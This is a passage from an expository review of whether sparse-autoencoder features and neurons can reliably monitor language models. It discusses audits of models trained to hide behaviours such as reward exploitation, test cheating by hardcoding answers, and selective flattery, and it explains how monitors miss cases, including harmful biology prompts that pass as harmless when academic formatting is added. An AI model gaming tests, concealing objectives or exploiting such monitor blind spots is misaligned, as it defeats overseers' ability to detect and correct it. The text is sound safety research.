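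Some models trained on human-written answers or code gave misaligned and slightly incoherent answers, even though the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think a different mechanism was responsible. If so, a monitor built on this feature would miss bad behavior that arises this way. They also caution that their training was brief and its effect very obvious. Longer and broader training could change the model too much for an ordinary dictionary to still work.

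### Audits of models with hidden behaviors

In an audit, investigators look for a behavior without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an audit on a model they had trained to exploit its reward and conceal doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found this hidden objective. The count alone doesn't show how much a dictionary helped. Marks and colleagues also introduced a purely behavioral method, in which the model writes the user's next message and may reveal what it learned in training.

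Sheshadri and colleagues measured each tool's contribution separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses. For the dictionary tool, they ran the altered model on 50 general prompts, took the most active features from an existing dictionary for the original Llama model, and dropped tokens where the active features had no common theme.

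With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The dictionary gave little benefit for any type of model. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58 percent without access to the model's internals.

The dictionary did help with one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs through conversation and in 8 with the dictionary. Features for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to the right questions. With each of the two best behavioral tools, it succeeded in 15 runs. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The dictionary showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent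 kept asking general questions about code and missed the behavior.

In that second case the old features still worked on the changed model, but the investigator failed to use them. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But the method is also part of the problem, because a feature can be active only on inputs that somebody runs. One group of models gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or altered the models' internals helped expose this. If the 50 general prompts never mention such a researcher, the relevant feature may not activate.

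Developers have since used dictionaries on their own flagship models. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lists sparse autoencoder features among the methods its staff tried as practical tools for investigating the model. The report for Claude Mythos Preview describes similar work on episodes of misaligned behavior. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, criticizes that report for not applying its two main sets of tools, the features and a set of directions for emotions, to the same key episodes. According to an unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained the Mythos dictionary on a snapshot from the model's later training rather than on the base model. If so, the model had less opportunity to change between the dictionary's training and the audit, and the Mythos results do not test whether a base model's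 features survive chat training.

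## Do features detect a concept reliably when the subject matter changes?

A monitor built on a feature can raise a false alarm, when the feature is active but the concept is absent, or miss the concept, when it is present but the feature is inactive. Unfamiliar material can cause both errors, as verse did in the toy dictionary.

Misses usually matter more to an auditor than false alarms, because nothing draws attention to a miss. Suppose a model handles a million conversations, of which 100 are about building weapons, and a feature is active on 60 of those 100 and on 1,000 harmless ones. An auditor can read the 1,060 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but would have to read the other 998,940 to find the 40 misses. With a billion conversations, though, the same rate would produce a million false alarms, more than any team could read.

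### Misses on familiar subjects

Analysts label a feature by reading passages that activate it, so they can find false alarms but not misses, which are passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for misses directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The writing model saw the passages but no label, so a bad label could not lower the score.

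They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, including most of the 1,347 that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable. But 82 of these activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. Human raters then compared a sample of the missed texts with the original passages. They judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature, so most of the missed texts were fair examples of the concept. One known cause of these misses is that a narrower feature, such as one for algebra, can activate in place of a general one for mathematics.

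These figures probably understate the problem for an auditor. Tian and colleagues could test only features with at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, which excluded rare concepts. The new texts also imitated passages that each feature already detected, so a real change of subject could cause more misses.

### Directions that have a meaning only in one kind of text

A change of subject can also alter what a direction represents. The BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed from one collection of sentences to another was early evidence of this. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the change partly to the collections. Each occupied its own region of activation space, so a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The sentences that scored highest along a given direction therefore came from a different region in each collection.

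They distinguished global concepts, whose directions have the same meaning everywhere, from dataset-level concepts, whose directions are meaningful only in the region that one dataset occupies. To look for both, they checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 27 percent of word-neuron pairs in novels and 22.7 percent in a set of Wikipedia passages. It was true of only 7.4 percent in both, which suggests that some directions are meaningful only within one dataset.

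### A classifier for dangerous biology prompts

The most favorable result for features comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). They built two kinds of classifier to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. One used a dictionary's features, and the other was a linear probe on the raw activations. For the hardest test, they translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewrote them in encodings such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

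They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is about 0.83.

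On the translated and re-encoded prompts, the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the probe had 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts. In one example, the probe no longer classified a harmless question about pneumonia as harmless when it was written in text-message spelling, but the feature classifier still did.

An AUC doesn't show how many harmful prompts a monitor would miss, because that depends on the threshold score at which the monitor raises an alarm. In the small example, a threshold of 0.5 gives no false alarms but misses one of the three harmful prompts, while a threshold of 0.15 catches all three but gives one false alarm.

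The result also depended on how Bricken and colleagues prepared the data. About 90 percent of the dictionary's training mix was biology text, which improved the feature classifier on every test set except one. If the model had been trained on text with tags marking the human's and the assistant's turns, the texts for the dictionary and the classifier needed the same tags. The classifier worked best on synthetic prompts when it used each feature's highest activation in the prompt. On the one test set labeled "human", the raw activations did slightly better.

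So the experiment shows transfer to new forms of a subject that the dictionary had seen in abundance. It doesn't test a new subject.

The same study also caused misses on purpose. In the classifier's training data, prompts that asked for academic formatting were mostly harmless, and the classifier had learned to treat a feature for such formatting as a sign of harmlessness. The researchers made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding requests for things like an abstract or a word count. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. A monitor can therefore miss a harmful prompt even if its features for dangerous biology work perfectly, because an irrelevant feature can outweigh them. The features did help the researchers find this weakness. When they used the raw activations to look for misleading phrases instead, both classifiers still rated most of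 the harmful prompts harmful.

### Can the model answer the question?

Heindrich and colleagues varied the subject matter. They studied "answerability", whether a model can answer a question from the information it has, because this depends on different knowledge in different subjects. A feature that detects it would be useful in practice, since a model that can't answer may make something up.

They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and dictionaries of about 131,000 features for two of its layers. To find candidates, they took 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages with questions, and looked for single features whose activity on the last token best predicted whether the passage contained the answer. They also trained linear probes on the same examples. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80 percent of the time and the probes about 90 percent.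 The probes had an advantage here because training could adjust every number in them to fit SQuAD.

The researchers then tested the chosen features on four other datasets. At the later of the two layers, the results were erratic.

| Test | An unanswerable case | How the SQuAD features did |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | A passage reports an arrest, and the question asks where it happened | A few matched the linear probe |
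| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question paired with a passage about something similar | Poorly |
| Equations | The values of $n$ and $u$ are given, and the question asks for $n \times t$ | Several did well |
| Celebrities | The age of a person whose name the researchers made up | A few did fairly well, while the probe did badly |

Performance was generally worse at the earlier layer, and both methods did especially poorly on celebrities. Small changes to the prompt's wording made little difference to either method, so ordinary sensitivity to phrasing can't explain the failures.

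The dictionary often did contain a suitable feature. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features that were more than 80 percent accurate on it, but these were different from the ones they had found using SQuAD. An auditor who had only SQuAD would have chosen the wrong features for equations or celebrities at the earlier layer.

Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature. Starting from BoolQ instead of SQuAD made many results considerably worse. The researchers suspect that BoolQ's unanswerable questions represent only one way for a question to be unanswerable, since they were all made by mixing up passages and questions.

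The model may have no single concept of answerability. An undefined variable and an unknown name can both make a question unanswerable, but the model may represent them separately. If so, the features found on SQuAD could be detecting a narrower concept correctly, and the auditor's label for them would be too broad. The probes' results also fit this explanation. Their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets varied a lot with the random choice of training examples, so training them did not reliably find a general direction either.

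### Larger comparisons with linear probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared features and probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing basketball players' names or happy tweets. When training data was plentiful and balanced, a researcher who could choose between features and probes did slightly worse on average than one who had only probes. Features gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled.

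For eight of the tasks, the researchers made or borrowed test sets that differed from the training examples. Three were translations, three changed people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests of grammar and logic. Classifiers built on features often did worse than ordinary probes on these sets.

The classifiers may have done worse when the data changed because they relied on features that were only accidentally related to the task. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then kept only the most relevant one. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the classifiers had lost, so the relevant features themselves were failing on the new data.

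The clearest example is a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was weaker on the phrase in each of 15 other languages than in English, and it was inactive on the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also questioned the comparison behind Anthropic's favorable result. Taking the highest value across a prompt suits features, which are each supposed to mean one thing, better than it suits the individual numbers in an activation, which may mean nothing on their own. The comparison therefore put raw activations at a disadvantage. On 60 of their own datasets, features pooled by highest value beat a probe on the last token 19.6 percent of the time. When they added a better probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, features won only 8.7 percent of the time.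 They had no access to Anthropic's data, so this doesn't overturn the score of 0.96, but it suggests that the advantage may be unusual.

### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried a task closer to an auditor's work, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained their detectors on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others, with requests from different sources. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a harmful text.

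Features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which had an AUC above 0.999. The researchers had expected features to do well there, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. No single feature fit the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 features fit them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

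In another experiment, Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary had discarded information about harmful intent that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar prompts can be misleading.

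It's not clear why the features did so badly. Harmful intent may be too vague to express with a few of the model's concepts, although the probe's success counts against this. The dictionary may also lack some of the directions it needs. In an experiment with artificial data whose true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries recovered only 9 percent of those features while explaining 71 percent of the variance. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that results on unfamiliar data are poor partly because the data combines known concepts in new ways.

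Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the team had also shifted from trying to understand models completely to work it could check against specific safety goals.

Marks, whose team had run the audit of a model with a hidden objective, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize much better than a probe. The experiment tests the idea that a classifier generalizes better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and that idea could be false however good the dictionary is. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. Nanda replied that the size of the gap still suggested a failure to find the right concepts, and that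 several other attempts to use features had also failed.

Marks has a point about completeness, but an auditor who relies on a few features to flag harmful prompts is using much the same method as the DeepMind classifiers, and would miss prompts for the same reasons. Probes are the better choice for this task if labeled examples exist, although their failure on celebrities shows that they aren't reliable on every subject.

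### A concept missing from the dictionary's data

Most of these studies used dictionaries that had probably been trained on some text about the test subject. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, removed a concept from the training data entirely. They trained dictionaries on the image model DINOv3's activations for photographs in ten classes, with and without the photographs of one class, the tench, a freshwater fish.

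One method treats a concept as a set of examples and measures how well a group of features picks out that set. A picture counts as detected only if every feature in the group is active. Adding a feature can therefore remove false alarms, but it can also add misses. If two features are each independently active on 80 percent of tench pictures, both are active on only 64 percent.

When the training data included pictures of tench, one feature in the best type of dictionary identified them with an F1 of 0.98. When it didn't, the best combination of other features reached 0.80. In the ReLU dictionary, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. At those rates, the combination would find 61 of 100 tench pictures and miss 39, with about four false alarms. An auditor who checked only the flagged pictures would see that nearly all were correct and could easily conclude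 that the detector worked well.

Even this case is optimistic, because the researchers chose the combination using labeled tench pictures, which an auditor could not do for an unknown danger. Tench were also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest in the original activations.

Zhang and colleagues separately tested for false alarms on strange inputs. They generated artificial activations outside the region occupied by the real data and counted how many activated the features chosen for known concepts. When the artificial activations made up a fifth of the test data, about 2 percent of them activated those features in the photograph experiment, and less than 1 percent did in a similar experiment with restaurant reviews and other Yelp text. However, a feature that stays inactive on nonsense can still miss many real examples of its concept. The artificial activations also pointed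 in random directions, so they were probably easier to exclude than realistic material that resembles the concept.

Choosing features to exclude strange inputs also made them less accurate on familiar ones. When the researchers gave the artificial activations more weight in choosing features for the photographs, the error on real pictures rose from 0.041 to 0.066 in the ReLU dictionaries and from 0.019 to 0.049 in the other type. An auditor has to test separately for low false alarms on strange inputs, good detection of familiar concepts and full coverage of a new concept.

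### Concepts that nobody thought to label

All the comparisons with probes started with a concept chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains most of the negative results. They think dictionaries are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

Peng and colleagues describe a project that asked what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers found features whose activity predicted clicks, had a language model label them, and treated each label as a hypothesis. They could then check the headlines for the concept directly, without using the feature. Misses matter less in this kind of work, because a feature for surprise that responds to only half of the surprising headlines may still lead researchers to consider surprise as an explanation, and the direct check can correct the count. Peng and colleagues acknowledge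 that the same misses directly reduce a monitor's performance.

In the DeepMind project, a feature that seemed to represent question marks was among the best at separating harmful training prompts from harmless ones. The researchers looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar faults before training any of the final classifiers, so the dictionary contributed to the probe's near-perfect score. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with probes alone.

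Other tools can sometimes find the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a period more often than human-written ones. They later got the same clue from an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it was most active. But training that probe required a set of texts labeled as human or AI.

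Features can also depend less on the quality of people's labels. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature often differed from the labels and seemed to be right. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the labels on 25 percent of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote considerably more often than did the linear probe, which was trained on the faulty labels.

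An auditor could combine the two methods by using a dictionary to identify a possible danger, then collecting examples of it and training a probe to detect more. The dictionary's feature for that danger doesn't have to detect every case, but it does have to be active in some of the text the auditor examines. Otherwise the auditor won't know which examples to collect.

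## Do larger dictionaries keep general concepts or split them into special cases?

A general feature for deception might respond to a kind of deception missing from the dictionary's training data. If the dictionary instead has separate features for phishing emails, perjury and cheating at cards, a new kind of deception might activate none of them. The training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction with little feature activity, which special cases sometimes achieve better than general concepts do.

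### Why the training loss can favor special cases

Suppose a model represents a phishing email by adding two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for deception and one for email. A dictionary with a feature for each direction reconstructs the activation exactly, with both features at strength 1 and a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single phishing feature that points halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and a smaller penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. But the phishing feature takes up a place in the dictionary, which is worthwhile only if the sample contains enough phishing. A larger dictionary has room for more such specific features.

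In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature from a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary, which had about 1 million features. They found two in its place in the dictionary of 4 million features, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Both larger dictionaries also had features for new concepts, including a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, where the smallest dictionary had nothing similar.

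Splitting a concept can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". An analyst who finds both can monitor both. But on unfamiliar inputs, the narrower features together may not cover every case. For example, eleven features for San Francisco could still leave out a neighborhood that the dictionary's training data rarely mentioned.

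### How a specific feature can silence a general one

Sometimes a larger dictionary keeps the general feature, but the feature no longer activates on some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and their main example is the word "short". The model has a direction $g$ for "starts with S" and a direction $h$ for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Because "short" always starts with S, its activation is $g + h$. If the dictionary had one accurate feature for each direction, both would be active on the word, with a total penalty of $2\lambda$.

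Absorption changes both features. The direction of the "short" feature becomes $g + h$, so this feature now supplies the "starts with S" part as well. If the general feature were still active, the reconstruction would contain $g$ twice, so its encoder changes from $g$ to $g - h$. On another word that starts with S, it still computes $(g-h)\cdot g = 1$. On "short" it computes

$$(g-h)\cdot(g+h) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

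Both words are still reconstructed exactly, and the penalty on "short" falls to $1.41\lambda$. The general feature has acquired an exception.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty in this way whenever one concept occurs only alongside another. They also trained dictionaries on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the specific concept absorbed the general one, while the features for the two independent concepts stayed accurate.

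In Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and identified such tokens with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the general feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

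The researchers tested whether the model used this contribution by removing one feature at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first subtracted the part of its direction that lay along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

The researchers then measured absorption for each letter of the alphabet. The absorption rate is the fraction of tokens correctly classified by the probe on which every feature for the letter was inactive and one other feature clearly supplied the letter. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and others for small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases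 where several features share the absorbed concept or where the general feature is only weakly active.

First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token, but they are much more common than most concepts an auditor cares about. The reasoning still applies wherever a specific concept implies a general one, even if there are exceptions. In another artificial dataset, where the specific concept occurred with the general one 95 percent of the time, the general feature had a strength of 1.00 when its concept occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred.

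A feature's label doesn't show which examples of the concept the feature misses. A feature correctly labeled "deception" could be inactive on phishing emails because the dictionary has a separate phishing feature. An auditor who watched only the deception feature would miss those emails.

Absorption may do less damage on new kinds of deception. The general deception feature fails to activate on kinds that had enough examples in the dictionary's training data to get their own features, so it should still activate on a kind without one. But it could fail on a new kind that resembles one of these exceptions. Suppose the general feature's encoder subtracts the phishing direction, and a new kind of fraud has strength 1 along the deception direction and 0.9 along the phishing direction. The encoder computes $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, which a small threshold would turn into zero.

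### When general features can replace a missing one

Some concepts have no feature. The largest Claude dictionary lacks one for about 40 percent of London's boroughs, for example, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. To search for each concept, Templeton and colleagues ran a short prompt, took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude write their labels. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept. A feature labeled "mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a Feynman feature, but one whose label said "especially Richard Feynman" just barely would. A borough could therefore fail this test even if several features together represented it.

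Whether such a combination is enough depends on how the model represents the concept. Suppose Claude represented the borough of Hackney only as the sum of directions for London, local government and the east side of a city. Features for those three would reconstruct the activation completely. Now suppose Claude instead used the sum of directions for London, local government and Hackney itself, all equally long and at right angles to each other. The features for London and local government would then capture two-thirds of the activation's squared length and miss the part that distinguishes Hackney from other boroughs.

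The dictionary also has to contain the general features. If splitting has replaced a London feature with features for the city's best-known districts, the dictionary may have no feature that responds to an obscure district.

### Two dictionaries trained on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoders and their directions. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42 percent. These results are evidence against the idea that a dictionary lists the model's own concepts, because training it again should then produce roughly the same list.

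Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses concepts that another trained on the same text would find. The most frequently active features usually had counterparts in every dictionary and the rarest usually had none, although some fairly frequent features also lacked counterparts.

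Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. The low overlap between dictionaries does not show that individual features are meaningless. If a model had 437,000 concepts and each dictionary of 131,000 features learned a random selection of them, two dictionaries would share 30 percent of their features, and every feature would represent a real concept. But larger dictionaries would then share more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they share less, so random selection from a fixed list can't be the whole explanation. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main one either, because some changes that affect absorption had the opposite effect on overlap from the one expected if absorption were the main cause.

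Some concepts may not divide naturally into separate features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, colors and days of the week along curved shapes. A dictionary can cover a curve with several features that each respond to one stretch of it. One dictionary might have features for freezing, mild and hot weather, and another for cold, warm and scorching weather. Both could reconstruct the activations well, but the boundaries would come from the dictionaries rather than the model. A larger dictionary could also divide the curve into more stretches, which would look like splitting.

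The model uses these curves. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. Raising a single feature can instead push the activation off the curve, which may be one reason steering sometimes fails. A dictionary trained on text about ordinary weather might also have no feature for an extreme temperature, even if the model's curve extends that far.

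Méloux and colleagues treat disagreements between explanations as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data are enough to single out one explanation. If they aren't, an auditor should trust a feature more when it reappears in several dictionaries. But the rarest features seldom reappear, so this check would also discard many features that represent rare dangers.

### Nested dictionaries

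One remedy is to change the training so that it preserves general features. In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka dictionaries, in which a small set of features must reconstruct the activations by itself. A larger set that includes the first must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all these sets.

The "short" example shows why this should discourage absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the small inner set and the "short" feature is only in the full dictionary. If the general feature is active on "short", the inner set captures $g$ but misses $h$, so its squared error is 1. If absorption has made the general feature inactive on "short", the inner set captures nothing and its error is 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption would reduce the sparsity penalty by about 0.06 but increase the inner set's error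 by 1.

This works only for general concepts that training places in an inner set. "Starts with S" would probably be placed there, because it helps to reconstruct a large share of all tokens. Deception by an AI system covers many different situations but may still be rare in a sample of text, so training could leave it in the outer part of the dictionary, where more specific features can still absorb it.

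Analysts can also try to recover general concepts from an ordinary dictionary. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first, and it broke an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption also leaves a mismatch between the general feature's encoder and its direction, because the encoder subtracts something that the direction does not contain. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to detect absorption, but caution that it can have other causes.

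### A theory in which general features return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that much larger dictionaries can solve the problem without nesting. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding a few basic features, called atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this list is the only efficient one. Any dictionary with fewer features that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

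They also proved that a dictionary too small to hold every atom still learns the most common ones, provided that training comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction and allows a suitable number of active features. As the dictionary grows, it adds rarer atoms. Their example of how a general feature can disappear and return uses a model with atoms for pets, dogs and cats:

- With one feature for the whole family, the dictionary learns a mixture that is active on any pet.
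- With two features, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature covers all pets.
- With three features, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. In one test, they looked for a general feature that was active on any text starting with "a". The table gives the percentage of texts that activated this feature, grouped by the texts' first two letters.

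| Features in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the dictionary of 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general feature in most cases. The largest dictionary had both the general feature and the specific ones. Across first letters, places and biological species, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features best recovered both general and specific concepts.

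This seems to conflict with the finding that larger dictionaries had more absorption. The number of features each dictionary can use at once may partly explain the difference. Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active features per text in their largest dictionaries and 32 or 64 in most of the smaller ones. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip in the middle disappeared. Chanin and colleagues likewise found more absorption when fewer features were active, but they doubted that adjusting size or sparsity would be enough to solve the problem.

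The two papers also make different assumptions about concept strength. In the simplest absorption example, the general and specific concepts are always equally strong. If "starts with S" has strength 0.5 and "short" has strength 1, the activation is $0.5g + h$, but after full absorption the dictionary reconstructs it as $g + h$, with a squared error of 0.25. Absorption is therefore less advantageous if the specific concept is sometimes stronger, as the theory of Peng and colleagues allows. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept in their artificial data, absorption weakened but did not disappear. With both concepts at strength 1, the general feature had a strength of only 0.22.

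The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different text will share the features that are common in both texts. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections, such as one built from Wikipedia and another that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 percent of the features had a match, depending on the pair of dictionaries. When they instead used a standard method to find the directions along which the data vary most, at most 15 percent of those directions had a match. Some of the mismatches between dictionaries may come from random starting weights rather than from differences in the text.

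This is good evidence that part of a dictionary doesn't depend on the sample. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 also had matches in every larger dictionary, so larger dictionaries don't replace all general features with special cases. However, the theory guarantees only features that are common enough in the sample, which might exclude a rare danger. The experiments also used one representation for each whole text, whereas most safety research uses the activations inside language models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

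### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Researchers could instead study the model's own neurons. Because these are parts of the model, dictionary training can't split, absorb or omit them, and a different random seed can't change them. In the essay that revived this approach, Cammarata reexamined the image neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that both have in common. If so, the neuron represented a single, more general concept rather than two unrelated ones.

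Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In image models, ordinary architectural improvements alone made 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. The MIT Technology Review article also reported doubts from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

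Other studies support parts of the case for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as dictionary features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata and other Goodfire researchers tested how many neurons one Qwen model needs on each token. In each layer, the model selects parts containing 4,096 neurons to process the token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of these and setting the others to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

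This result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token when each was allowed the same rise in loss. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more. An auditor of a large model may therefore have to read many more neurons to understand a single token.

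Neurons also have to represent the concepts an auditor cares about. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers of Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 percent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Randomly chosen neurons were also harder to interpret than randomly chosen features. These results suggest that some concepts are visible only in combinations of neurons, though the researchers judged neurons by what activates them.

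Shone and Dunlap instead judged neurons in language models by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related. In a second study, they used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

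Using neurons avoids dependence on a dictionary's training data, but the neurons' labels still depend on the examples the labeler sees. An existing automated description of the "John" neuron did not mention John, because it described only when the neuron activates. Shone and Dunlap chose their detectors partly from such descriptions and from the passages that activated each neuron most, so their choices still depended on a sample of text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role involving tornadoes. A labeler whose sample contained no tornadoes would have called it a Colorado neuron, and an auditor would have had no reason to expect the other role.

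## Can a dictionary recognize familiar concepts in a new combination?

A new combination, such as the earlier case of a model using a supervisor's password to meet a deadline, contains only familiar concepts. An auditor with reliable features for those concepts might recognize it the first time it occurs. No sample of text could cover every such combination, because one thousand concepts taken five at a time form

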